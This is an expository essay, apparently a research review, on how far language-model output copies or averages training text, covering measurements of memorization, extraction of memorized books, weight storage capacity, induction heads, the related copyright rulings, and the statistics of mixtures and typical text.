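| Frozen knowledge | They can't revise beliefs, because their weights are fixed | Yes, unless only a change of weights counts as revision |
| Social normative | They can't answer for what they write, so they take no part in giving reasons | No: it depends on what reasoning requires and on which roles people allow |
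| Teleological | They have no goals of their own | Only if the critic says what would count as a goal |
| Spiritual | They lack consciousness, a soul or some other ingredient beyond computation | No |

Manheim considers the Markovian version untenable and the optimization-artifact version nearly so, citing the models' results in contest and research mathematics. He counters the claim of frozen knowledge by pointing to models' ability to learn from the prompt, which Zekri and colleagues measured with strings of digits. He thinks the social version still holds as a claim about status, but doesn't show that the models lack any ability.

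His verdict on the Markovian version is right for Markov chains built from word counts but wrong for chains whose states are whole contexts, for the reasons in the previous section. He also reads the 2021 definition as a description of Markov chains, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's contrast between n-gram models and transformers. The table has no row for grounding, the connection between words and the things they are about, although the argument that training text contains only form depends on it. An eighth row would contain the claim that a system trained only on text has no access to what the text is about. Evidence could count against that claim if critics specified what such access would allow a system to do.

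He complains, with some justice, that one slogan lets people who disagree about nearly everything appear to agree, and that a critic who loses on one version can switch to another without saying so. The second charge has to be shown for each critic separately, since different critics may hold different versions. Defenders of the models make a similar mistake when they treat evidence against one version as evidence against all of them. A high score on new mathematics problems is strong evidence against the prediction that models will fail badly on unfamiliar problems, but it has no bearing on who is accountable when a model libels someone.

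### Flocks, and the demand for precision

Newer products combine many model calls. One plans a task, others write code, and others check the result. In *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI*, Salvaggio (February 2026) argues that the 2021 description still holds for the parts, and that the whole agent system is a "stochastic flock" of parrots. Salvaggio argues that the flock makes the old problems worse because errors build up unseen and responsibility becomes harder to trace.

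But a flock can do things that its members can't if something outside it selects among their outputs. Suppose that one attempt in five at a piece of code passes a set of tests. If the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The final code is then selected for passing the tests rather than picked at random from the attempts. Salvaggio accepts that these systems rewrite code until it works, but replies that it may work only in a narrow sense. A household finance calculator with a fixed number in its code might serve a single man well but leave a single mother with overdraft fees. That's a good objection to trusting the tests, but it applies to human programmers too and has little to do with whether language models are like parrots.

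In a later post, *On Flocks*, Salvaggio moves away from the parrot metaphor when writing about agent systems, partly because of Mitchell's clarification and partly because audiences stop listening once they hear "stochastic parrots". In the exchange that followed, Bender objected that the hostility to the phrase is not unrelated to misogyny, and that dropping it to avoid the hostility is a privilege. Salvaggio agreed about the misogyny. None of this bears on whether the description is accurate. On that question, Salvaggio has one small quibble with the words "without any reference to meaning", because models do refer to meaning under some definitions, including some in media studies.

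Ray and Guest (2026), in *Contra Literacy-Laundering*, want to keep the phrase "stochastic parrot" and use it more carefully. They see one camp that uses it to counter hype and another that softens its criticism whenever the models improve, and they think both miss the point. They grant that the models work, but ask in what sense they work and who loses out as a result. They want the phrase used with "mechanistic precision" to specify what people give up when they hand over mental work. Precision would help, but a description of the mechanism can't by itself show who loses out, because that depends on employers, schools and prices. And if the mechanism is supposed to be copying, a precise account must first define what counts as a copy.

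### Four grades of copying

Suppose the training text contains the two sentences "The old ferry left the harbour at dawn with eleven passengers" and "The mail train left the station at noon". A model could use them in four ways.

| Grade | Output | What it shares with the training text |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | The old ferry left the harbour at dawn with eleven passengers. | Every word, in order |
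| Near-verbatim | The old ferry left the harbour at sunrise with twelve passengers. | Nine of eleven words, in the same places |
| Recombination | The old ferry left the station at noon. | Two four-word pieces, from different sentences |
| Imitation | A rusty trawler slipped from the quay before daybreak carrying nine sailors. | The pattern: a vessel, a departure, a time, a number of people |

People usually picture verbatim copying when they hear "copier", and a simple search finds it. Near-verbatim copying repeats a passage with small changes, so the search has to allow some differences, and somebody has to decide how many. The output still has one identifiable source, and an author whose passage came back with two words changed would rightly call it a copy. However, the changes may alter its meaning. For example, if the source correctly says there were eleven passengers and the output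 gives a different number, the model has copied the sentence but got the fact wrong.

Recombined output has no single source. The output about the ferry contains five runs of four words, and four of them appear in the training text. Only "ferry left the station", which spans the join, is new. Yet the sentence makes a claim that neither source makes, and the claim is false, since ferries don't leave from railway stations. Accurate pieces can therefore combine into a false sentence. Recombination is also the grade that best fits the authors' own words, which were "stitching" in 2021 and, in 2026, Mitchell's smaller spans and Bender's remix. Its significance depends on the length of the pieces, because almost every English sentence is a recombination of single words. Recombination also doesn't show that nobody meant anything. A kidnapper who cuts a ransom note out of newspapers has copied every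 word, but the family still understands what he wants.

If a model only imitates its training text, a search of that text won't find a matching passage. The sentence about the trawler doesn't share two consecutive words with either source. A model that writes it has learned how reports of departures are usually written, much as a junior reporter does by reading the shipping news. Calling the model a "copier" in this sense means only that it learned from examples.

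## How much of the output is copied

Verbatim copying is the easiest of the four grades of copying to measure. Roughly a tenth of the text in a chatbot's responses to ordinary requests consists of strings of 50 characters or more that already exist on the web. Paragraph-length matches are rare. Some models have nevertheless stored particular books almost word for word, although their weights can hold only a tiny fraction of the training text.

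### What counts as a match

Any search for copies has to set a minimum length for a match, and the result depends heavily on that length. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) gives an example that uses letters instead of tokens. Suppose the training text is "hello world" and the output is "lloyd". One of the output's five letters, the "y", is new. Two of its four letter pairs are new, as are two of its three triples and both of its four-letter strings. So the output is 20%, 50%, 67% or 100% new, depending on whether the strings compared are one, two, three or four letters long.

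They then did the same with real text. The model, Pythia-12B, has 12 billion weights and was trained on the Pile, a public collection of 334 billion tokens. For comparison, they used Reddit posts and scientific papers that people wrote after the Pile was complete.

| Length of sequence | New in the model's text | New in people's text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens | 8% | 5% |
| 10 tokens | 93% | 98% |
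| 100 tokens | 99% | 100% |

The model copied 92% of its text if a two-token match counts as copying, but 1% if only a 100-token match counts. By the two-token measure, people copied 95% of theirs. The model's figures are hard to interpret without a human figure for comparison.

The human text used for comparison also has to be chosen carefully. Merrill and colleagues first tried documents from the Pile that the developers had kept out of training, but a quarter of them shared a 50-token passage with the training text. Web pages repeat one another so much that even text kept out of training can look copied.

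Cooper (2026) writes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that researchers usually require a match of 50 tokens, about 37 words, as evidence that a model has stored a passage. Cooper criticizes a paper that counted five-word matches and reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book. The paper pooled matches from output about a hundred times as long as the book. In that much text, a phrase like "two cups on the table" may well appear even if the model has stored none of the book. Cooper accepts that the paper's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are real copying.

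A fixed minimum length is only a rule of thumb, since some long strings are easy to guess. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose running the same test on comparable text the model can't have seen. They gave OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion weights, passages from Wikipedia and checked whether it produced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.5% of the passages that were in its training text, but also for 1.8% of those that weren't. About a quarter of the apparent copying was therefore probably good prediction.

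### From GPT-2 to Pythia

McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues (2021) made an early and thorough measurement of copying in *How much do language models copy from their training data?*, using a set of tests called RAVEN. They had GPT-2 and three smaller models continue passages written by people, then compared each continuation with what the human author wrote next.

In text from the smaller models, which were trained on Wikipedia, 2–3% of two-word sequences were new, meaning they did not appear in the training text, compared with 6% in the human text. For three-word sequences, the figures were 17–22% and 31%. For sequences longer than about six words, the models' text had a higher share of new sequences than the human text. In one of the smaller models, 74% of sentences had a grammatical structure that no training sentence had, and GPT-2 coined words such as "IKEA-ness". Yet several of GPT-2's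 outputs matched the training text for more than 1,000 words.

Merrill and colleagues found the opposite of RAVEN's pattern in Pythia. Compared with human text, slightly more of the model's two-token sequences were new, but fewer of its ten-token sequences were. The researchers suggest that the larger model and training text may explain this. The baseline may also matter, because RAVEN took its human text from the same collection as the training text, where duplicates make human writing look copied. When Merrill and colleagues compared Pythia with held-out text from the Pile, more of the model's sequences were new at every length, so RAVEN's favourable result for long sequences may partly reflect its baseline.

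The sampling settings also differed. RAVEN drew each word from the 40 most likely, and such limits reduce novelty. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect. In Pythia's text, 93% of ten-token sequences were new at a temperature of 1, 71% at 0.5 and 69% at zero. The phrase "random copy" fits this result poorly, because the text has more in common with the training text when the choice of tokens is less random. McCoy and colleagues found that every setting that made the text more novel also seemed to make it worse.

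### Ordinary requests to chatbots

Pythia and GPT-2 only continue text, and few people use such models directly. *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google on 3,696 everyday requests, such as writing a travel blog post about Rwanda or a tutorial on changing a tyre. The companies do not disclose their training text, so the researchers searched ten terabytes of web text from before April 2022 instead. They counted every character in the output that was part of a string of at least 50 characters also found in the web text, excluding anything already in the request. Fifty characters is only eight or nine words, far less than the 50-token standard.

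By this measure, average overlap ranged from about 7% for Google's Gemini 1.5 models to just over 15% for Claude 3 Opus. The task affected overlap more than the model did. Encyclopedia articles had an average overlap of more than 27%, while half of the short stories had none. Real conversations with older models, taken from two public collections, had similar rates.

People writing the same kinds of text copied less than the models did. For short stories, film reviews and explanations for laypeople, at least half of the human texts had no overlap. The average overlap for human film reviews was still above 7%, because a few reviewers plagiarized extensively. Of 135 reviews with an overlap of at least 80%, 101 contained copies of older reviews on the same site and 21 were copies from elsewhere.

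Some of the 15% may be common phrasing that the model didn't copy. "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse" is exactly 50 characters long, and a model could produce it as any fluent writer would. To see how much memorization contributes, Aerni and colleagues asked models to write news articles about events from before and after the models' training ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. They attribute the difference to memorization, but articles about later events also contain new names and phrases, which are less likely to match an older collection of web text.

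Long matches are better evidence of copying, but they are uncommon. About 2.5% of outputs contained a matching string of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes, and Claude 3 Haiku reproduced 1,024 characters of code for setting up a web server. Asking for completely original text lowered the average overlap of Meta's Llama 3.1 models from around 16% to around 6%, but outputs across the models still occasionally contained matching strings of 600–700 characters.

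These chatbots date from 2024. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, studied newer models whose whole training text is public, so they could search it directly. The largest was OLMo 3, which has 32 billion weights and learned from about 6 trillion tokens. They counted the outputs that contained a match of at least 50 tokens with the training text. A model rarely produces a match that long by guessing. In the Wikipedia test, OLMo 2 exactly completed 0.02% of unseen passages, against 0.74% of passages from its training text.

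| What the model received | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more |
|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence similar to the training text but not in it | 1.4–2.8% |
| The opening of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |
| No text at all | 1.9–41.4% |

The 41.4% is for OLMo 3, and most of its long matches that the researchers inspected were code and coding exercises. The other models' long matches were largely licences, code, templates and formulaic notices from old newspapers. Given no text to continue, a model presumably produces whatever most often begins a document. All three models had only been pretrained, and Barmina and colleagues warn that post-training could change the rates in either direction. For ordinary sentences, fewer than one output in a hundred contained a long copy.

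### Why some passages stick

Models often reproduce licences and templates because these occur so often in the training text. Each time a passage appears, training adjusts the weights slightly towards predicting it. Pythia, for example, reproduced part of a software licence that occurs 45,000 times in the Pile, its training set. After the first few words of such a passage, the next word is also nearly fixed, and Izzo found that models match the training frequencies best in these contexts.

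RAVEN's examples fit this explanation. The Wikipedia text contained 159 articles about different years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and many of them shared sentences. All three smaller models reproduced one 100-word passage that occurs 56 times. Conversely, *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on web text with all duplicates removed. When there was enough training text, the models gave the exact continuation of training passages about as often as that of passages they had never seen.

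A model can copy a passage even if it isn't repeated in the training text. Barmina and colleagues found that when one model generated text without a prompt, 6.6% of its outputs contained a 50-token passage that occurs only once in its training text.

Larger models also tend to copy more. Merrill and colleagues found that the longest match with the training text ending at a given token averaged 4.2 tokens in the smallest Pythia model and 6.2 in the largest. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarizes earlier research as showing that memorization rises consistently with both model size and repetition.

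The length of the prompt affects how much copied text appears in the output. A few common words could continue in thousands of ways, but a long excerpt from a book can narrow the possibilities to one. So a longer excerpt can reveal that a model has memorized a passage even if a shorter one doesn't. But no prompt can bring out a passage that training left no trace of.

### Whole books

Average rates of copying can hide extreme cases. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. For each passage, they calculated the probability that the model, given the preceding text, would produce the next 50 tokens exactly. This is the product of 50 probabilities, one for each token, so it is usually tiny. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 0.5, the product is about one in 10¹⁵.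 Even at 0.9 per token, it is only about 0.5%.

They counted a passage as memorized if the product was at least 0.1%. As a check, they ran the test on a novel published after the models were trained. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, every passage had a product less than a trillionth of the threshold.

Most models had memorized very little of most books, with some striking exceptions. The table gives the share of each novel (*Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim*) that a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability.

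| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion weights | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

All three models learned from a collection that includes both novels, so a book's presence in the training text is clearly not enough to make a model reproduce it. Fans and critics have quoted *Harry Potter* widely online, which probably explains much of the difference between the books. Size alone can't explain the large difference between the two Llama models, because they have nearly the same number of weights. The later one may have been trained on the book, or quotations from it, many more times.

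Llama 3.1 had memorized only about 0.6% of passages in a random sample from the whole collection. But it had memorized nearly all of George Orwell's *1984*, and Cooper and colleagues got it to write out almost the whole of *Harry Potter* in one run.

*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports that researchers recovered four whole books, including *Harry Potter* and *1984*, almost verbatim from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model. The researchers were trying to extract the books, so the result is evidence of what the model's weights contain and doesn't measure how often ordinary users receive copied text.

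### How much text the weights can hold

Morris and colleagues measured how much a model can store by training small models on random tokens. Random tokens contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by storing them. Each came from a vocabulary of 2,048, which makes it worth log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits of information. If a trained model still gives the correct token a probability of 1/2,048, it has stored nothing about it. If it gives a probability of 1, it has stored all 11 bits. In general, for a probability p,

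bits stored = 11 + log₂ p

so a probability of 1/4 means that the model has stored 9 of the 11 bits.

As the researchers added more random text, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. One model with 6.9 million weights held about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences of 64 tokens. At the same rate, a model with 8 billion weights could hold

8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes

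Morris and colleagues give the example of a model of this size trained on 15 trillion tokens. They give the size of that text as about 7 terabytes, which seems too low because that is less than half a byte per token. The Pile takes up 1,254 gigabytes for 334 billion tokens. At that ratio, 15 trillion tokens would take up about 56 terabytes, more than 15,000 times what the model could hold.

This comparison overstates the gap somewhat, because a model doesn't have to store what it can predict. Merrill and colleagues assume that most tokens carry at least 1.8 bits that even a very good model couldn't predict. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would still need about 3.4 terabytes, over 900 times the model's capacity.

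The figure of 3.6 bits per weight may not hold for a model with 8 billion weights, because the largest model in the random-token test had only 20 million, 400 times fewer. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures about 0.8 bits per weight in a different set-up. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits per weight for invented biographical facts that appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit for facts that appeared 100 times. But even at 4 bits per weight, the top of the range that *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives, the 8-billion-weight model would hold only 4 gigabytes.

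So a language model can't store its whole training text, but it can easily store particular texts. A novel of 100,000 words takes up about 0.6 megabytes, less than 0.02% of 3.6 gigabytes. A model can therefore contain copies even though it is far smaller than its training text, as Llama 3.1 and *Harry Potter* show. People who argue otherwise mistake a limit on how much a model can store per text on average for a limit on how much it can store of any one text.

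Limited storage may also help explain why models learn anything general. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models began to do better on new text once there was more training text than they could store. One theory they mention is that a model without room for every example has to use the same weights for many examples, and so learns what those examples share.

### Copying from the prompt

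Some of the text a model copies was never in its training text. If a user pastes in a letter and asks for a reply, the names in the reply come from the letter. In a deliberately extreme example, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked a chatbot version of OLMo 2 to repeat passages, half from its training text and half not, and it repeated both kinds equally often. The result shows that the chatbot can follow an instruction to copy, but it isn't evidence that the chatbot had memorized anything.

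Researchers at Anthropic described one mechanism for this kind of copying in 2021 and 2022. They called it an induction head, a part of the attention operation that continues a sequence from earlier in the prompt. Suppose that a prompt mentions "Mrs Quillfeather", split into the tokens "Mrs", "Quill" and "feather", and that the most recent token is again "Mrs". Two steps produce the name:

1. In an early layer, attention adds information about the preceding token to the vector at each position. The vector at "Quill" now includes the information that "Mrs" came before it.
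2. In a later layer, the induction head at the most recent position matches "Mrs" with that information and raises the score for "Quill".

Once "Quill" is in the context, the same two steps lead to "feather". The name doesn't have to occur in the training text, because the procedure works for any sequence that repeats. The model learned a general way of copying during training, but the text it copies here comes from the prompt. A search that ignores the prompt could wrongly count this as copying from the training text, so Aerni and colleagues discounted such matches.

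### Whether the weights are a copy in law

Courts have had to decide whether a language model, which is a file of numbers, can contain a copy of a work. In the United States, the first lawsuits mostly concerned training and output, and the first two decisions held that training can be fair use, an exception that permits limited use of a work without the owner's permission. Cooper and colleagues argue in a 2025 study that a model that has memorized most of a book may itself be an infringing copy, which a court could order destroyed. But their evidence also makes it harder to sue on behalf of all authors, because the amount memorized differs between books such as *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*.

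Two European courts reached different results in November 2025. In GEMA v OpenAI, a regional court in Munich considered the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple requests. The court ruled that the models contained the lyrics and that storing them in the weights was a reproduction under German copyright law, even though they existed there only as numerical values. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court in London ruled that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, because its weights did not store or reproduce them.

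The two rulings apply different laws to different kinds of model, but they also rest on different findings of fact. The Munich court found that the model's output matched particular songs. The London court found that the weights held no copies of the photographs, so it is unclear how it would have ruled on a model that had memorized a work as thoroughly as Llama 3.1 memorized *Harry Potter*. The Munich judgment was open to appeal, and in December 2025 the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

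## What it could mean to call the output an average

A model that has stored no passage word for word might still return something like the average of what people have written. Regina Rini gave one version of this idea in the 2020 symposium *Philosophers On GPT-3*, calling GPT-3 a "statistically abstracted representation of the contents of millions of minds". She pictured its training as a funnel that takes in Reddit posts, Wikipedia articles and news stories, and thought that asking GPT-3 a question was as close as anyone had come to talking to the zeitgeist. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang gave another version in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023), comparing the chatbot to an image file that has lost its fine detail to save space.

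"Average" can mean several things here, and they lead to different outputs. Suppose that 70% of the writers in the training text who name the capital of Australia correctly say Canberra, and 30% say Sydney. The mean of their answers would be a place between the two cities, perhaps the town of Goulburn. The most common answer would be Canberra every time. An average of the writers' habits would give Canberra 70% of the time and Sydney 30% of the time. Only this last average is close to the goal of pretraining, and a text drawn from it need not be typical.

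### No text lies halfway between two texts

The mean of a set of texts is undefined because we can't add "Canberra" to "Sydney" and divide by two, as we can with numbers. But a network turns words into vectors, which do have means, and some people base the comparison to an average on those vectors.

The Still Water blog post *Why your AI outputs feel "average"* uses this argument to defend Chiang's later remark that language models "take an average of the choices that other writers have made". According to the post, a model asked about Japan's capital in the Heian period takes a weighted average of the positions of the question's words and finds the word closest to it, "Kyoto".

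Attention computes weighted averages of vectors, but it averages over the words of one prompt, not over different writers' choices. These averages are also only intermediate steps. The network then transforms them in ways that aren't averaging, so using them doesn't make the output an average. A program that only looked for the word nearest the midpoint of the word vectors would continue "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" in the same way, because both have the same midpoint.

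Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, built something closer to a real averaging machine for text. Their network received a sentence with some words hidden and had to predict a vector for the hidden words, which a second network computed from the full sentence. The penalty was the squared distance between the two vectors. If several completions fit the gap, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on and vectors h₁, h₂ and so on, the prediction with the lowest expected penalty is their weighted average:

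best prediction = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

The average may not be near the vector of any sensible completion. When Dinh and Vo trained the network on 100,000 English sentences, its vectors for different texts became more and more alike. That makes the average easier to predict, but only by removing the differences between completions, and the vectors were of little use for other tasks. The same method remained stable on 100,000 photographs, where the surroundings of a missing patch usually leave less doubt about what belongs there. Dinh and Vo chose a training schedule that made it easy to observe the vectors becoming alike, so their result doesn't rule out better versions of the method. It does suggest why developers train language models to predict probabilities instead.

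### Why pixels turn grey and words don't

Averaging comes naturally to mind for images because of a simple fact about squared error. Say a program has to fill in a missing pixel that is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), and the penalty is the square of the distance between its guess g and the truth. The expected penalty is

½g² + ½(1 − g)²

Suppose a program guesses the value of a pixel that is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), and is scored by squared error. A guess of 0 or 1 gives an expected error of 0.5, and a guess of 0.5 gives 0.25. The program does best by guessing grey, even though the pixel is never grey. More generally, if white has probability p, the best guess is p, the mean of the pixel's possible values weighted by their probabilities.

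A language model gives a probability to each option instead of guessing a value on a scale. If white has a true probability of p and the model gives it a probability of q, the expected log loss is

−p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q = p. With p = 0.5, both programs arrive at the number 0.5, but for one it is a shade of grey and for the other it is the chance of picking white. The pixel that the second program draws is either fully black or fully white. A model that is unsure between "Canberra" and "Sydney" likewise keeps both options, and the decoder picks one.

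The contrast depends more on what the program predicts than on the logarithm. Squared error would also be lowest at q = p if it measured the distance between probabilities and outcomes instead of between colours. Penalties with this property are called "strictly proper". According to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026), log loss is essentially the only strictly proper penalty that depends solely on the probability assigned to what occurred.

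Log loss penalizes some mistakes much more than others. In the Canberra example, the lowest possible average loss is 0.61. A model that gives 5% to Perth, which no writer named, and scales down Canberra and Sydney to make room has an average loss of 0.66. A model that gives Sydney 0.1% and Canberra the rest has an average loss of 2.07. So training strongly discourages a model from giving almost no probability to something that people write, but only weakly discourages it from giving a little to something that nobody writes. Aboulalaâ links this asymmetry to hallucination, the production of plausible falsehoods. Even "an average of the writers' habits" is therefore only approximately right, because an imperfect model will give some probability to answers that none of the writers gave.

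### The prompt selects the writers

An average of probability distributions is called a mixture. To form one, we multiply each source's probabilities by that source's weight and add up the results. In the Canberra example, one group of writers always says "Canberra" and has a weight of 0.7, and the other always says "Sydney" and has a weight of 0.3. If we ask a model that has learned this mixture the same question a hundred times, starting afresh each time, about 70 of its answers will be "Canberra" and about 30 will be "Sydney", and no answer will be a blend of the two.

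The weights are shares of text, not shares of people. If each writer in the Sydney group named the capital five times as often as each writer in the Canberra group, "Sydney" would make up 68% of the mentions. People who post constantly, or whose posts others copy, therefore influence the probabilities more than others among Rini's "millions of minds".

The weights also change with the prompt. Take 1,000 passages that name the capital, 700 of which say Canberra and 300 Sydney. Suppose that a certain phrase occurs in 1% of the Canberra passages and 4% of the Sydney passages, which is 7 of the former and 12 of the latter. Of the 19 passages that contain the phrase, 12 say Sydney. So if the prompt contains the phrase, the right probability for "Sydney" is 12/19, or about 63%, up from 30%. In symbols,

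(0.3 × 4) ÷ (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.63

If each group uses the two phrases independently of each other, a second phrase with the same ratio would raise it to 87%. The prompt has changed which group's writing the model predicts.

A network can behave like this without a list of writers, as long as it has learned how the probabilities shift. Theorists often describe the process in terms of a hidden context. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats each document as if someone first drew a context at random and then drew words to suit it. In one of its examples the scene is a bar, and a program that used only the last few words would miss the setting and might continue with "three course menu". *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) argues, under some mathematical assumptions, that a network trained on next-token prediction learns to represent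 how probable each hidden concept is, given the text so far.

Amanda Askell, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a simple illustration in the same symposium as Rini. If a prompt introduced its writer as Sarah, who likes science, GPT-3 continued as Sarah and wrote favourably about science. If it introduced Bob, who thinks science is nonsense, GPT-3 continued as Bob and was unfavourable. A model that averaged the two would have been lukewarm both times. The philosopher David Chalmers compared GPT-3 to a chameleon for much the same reason. This counts against Rini's zeitgeist, since most prompts reach only some of the writers, although a short and neutral prompt may reach a great many. (Post-training also shifts the weights. A chatbot that its developers have rewarded for correct answers may say "Canberra" nearly every time, whatever people wrote.)

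### Averaging over what the text leaves out

"Average" is exactly the right word for the probabilities a model can learn from text alone. *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?* (Corielli, 2026) starts from the fact that what people write depends on much that never appears in the text, such as their intentions, the facts and the social setting. A model trained only on text can learn at most the text-only marginal, which is the set of probabilities averaged over these unknown circumstances. A particular network learns an approximation of this marginal.

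The text-only marginal is an average over the possible circumstances:

P(next token given the text) = sum over circumstances of P(circumstance given the text) × P(next token given the text and the circumstance)

A companion paper, *The Need for an External Observer* (2026), shows for the case of two possible circumstances that even a perfect predictor of the text-only marginal can become overconfident if the text so far happens to fit the wrong circumstance. Suppose a writer who knows that the capital is Canberra has picked up three of the Sydney group's phrases. The ideal text-only prediction is then a 96% probability of "Sydney". A larger network or more training text of the same kind wouldn't lower this figure, because it is already correct: 96% of the people who write like this do say Sydney. The prediction is overconfident only relative to what somebody knows about this writer beyond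 what can be learned from the text.

The error here comes from relying too heavily on one of the two groups, not from blending them. Corielli's remedy is to put the missing circumstances into the text, as developers do when they let a model search documents or use tools. If the prompt includes an atlas entry for Australia, the writer's favourite phrases have little effect on the answer.

The example also shows that a probable passage can be false. Aboulalaâ defines the probabilities a model is trained to estimate as how often passages occur in everything people write in a language, and concludes that a high probability means a passage is typical, not that it is correct.

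### Likely texts and typical texts

Rini also wrote that GPT-3's output follows the "likeliest semantic paths" of human expression. Taken literally, this describes the most probable text, which statisticians call the mode. Sampling isn't designed to find the mode, and even greedy decoding can miss it. Suppose an answer begins with "The" with probability 0.6 and "Canberra" with probability 0.4. There are ten equally probable ways to finish after "The", so each of those complete answers has a probability of 0.06. The answer has a 0.9 probability of ending after "Canberra", so the one-word answer has a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding picks "The" because it is the more probable first word, and so produces an answer one-sixth as probable as "Canberra".

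Sampled texts are typical in a technical sense, and the typical text is often very different from the most probable one. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2025) prove that as a model generates a longer and longer text, the text's log-perplexity almost certainly approaches the average entropy of the distributions its tokens came from. Log-perplexity is the average surprisal of the text's tokens, where a token's surprisal is −log₂ of its probability, measured in bits. The entropy of a next-token distribution is the surprisal to expect before the decoder draws the token. The actual surprisal at each step may be above or below the expected value, but these differences average out over a long text. The proof doesn't require the tokens to be independent. It only requires a lower limit, however small, on the probability of any token the decoder can pick.

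In the example of the hundred answers about Australia, the surprisal of "Canberra" is 0.51 bits and that of "Sydney" is 1.74 bits, so the entropy is 0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74, or about 0.88 bits. The most probable sequence is "Canberra" a hundred times, but its log-perplexity is 0.51, well below the entropy, so it is far from typical. The sequences with a log-perplexity within 0.1 bits of the entropy contain 22 to 38 "Sydneys", and more than nine runs in ten will produce one of these. A typical text therefore contains improbable choices about as often as expected from their probabilities.

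Mudireddy and colleagues tested the theorem on GPT-2 and on a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. The models' own texts matched its prediction, but other texts did not. For the Llama model, a human-written magazine article and a text from one of OpenAI's models both had a log-perplexity well above the entropy. Excerpts from *Alice in Wonderland* and *The Great Gatsby* fell below it because the model had memorized them. The average entropy for the *Alice* excerpt was only 0.11 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 99% for each correct token. Even so, randomly sampled text would be expected to depart from the book after about 100 tokens.

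The theorem implies that the typical texts are a vanishingly small fraction of all grammatical texts of the same length. This does not prove that they are much the same. The proof assumes little more than that the model assigns some sentences a higher probability than others, which would be true of any writer with preferences. A tiny fraction can also contain an enormous number of texts. For example, sequences with exactly 30 "Sydneys" make up only one in 43,000 of all possible sequences of a hundred answers, but there are about 3 × 10²⁵ of them.

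The theorem also doesn't constrain content. Two court reports with opposite verdicts can have the same log-perplexity, and some of the long outputs that fitted the theorem were ungrammatical and repetitive. "Typical" here means typical of the model's own probabilities. Only measurement can show whether those probabilities cover a narrower range than human writing does.

### How well the blurry JPEG fits

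Chiang begins with a photocopying error from 2013. A German construction company copied a floor plan whose three rooms had areas of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and in the copy all three labels read 14.13. To save space, the copier's software stored a single image for regions that looked alike, and the labels were similar enough that it stored only one of them. Chiang suggests that hallucinations are errors of this kind, plausible enough that people notice them only by checking the original.

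Later in the essay, Chiang compares ChatGPT to image software that replaces a missing pixel with the average of its neighbours. The photocopier worked differently, replacing one sharp number with another. If it had averaged the labels, it would have printed 17.55 or a smudge. The photocopier is the better comparison for a model that writes "Sydney", and Chiang partly acknowledges this when he says that the blurriness doesn't make the picture as a whole look less sharp.

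Chiang's example of averaging has the same weakness. He says that when ChatGPT is asked to describe losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence, it produces text that lies between two points in "lexical space". A mixture of the two sources would sometimes be the Declaration and sometimes a note about laundry. The result he quotes keeps the Declaration's sentence structure and applies it to garments and their mates. It fully satisfies both requirements, whereas an average of two pixels would be half of each.

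The mathematics of compression supports part of the comparison. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes the loss in next-token prediction as a measure of compression, a view that goes back to Shannon. Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same model. To transmit a token, the sender needs about as many bits as the token's surprisal. With Jurafsky and Martin's probabilities for the token after "So long and thanks for", that is 1.2 bits for "all" and 3.6 for "that". The receiver runs the model and uses the bits to identify each token, which recovers the text exactly. The model and the right bits together therefore provide lossless compression, and a lower prediction loss means a shorter message.

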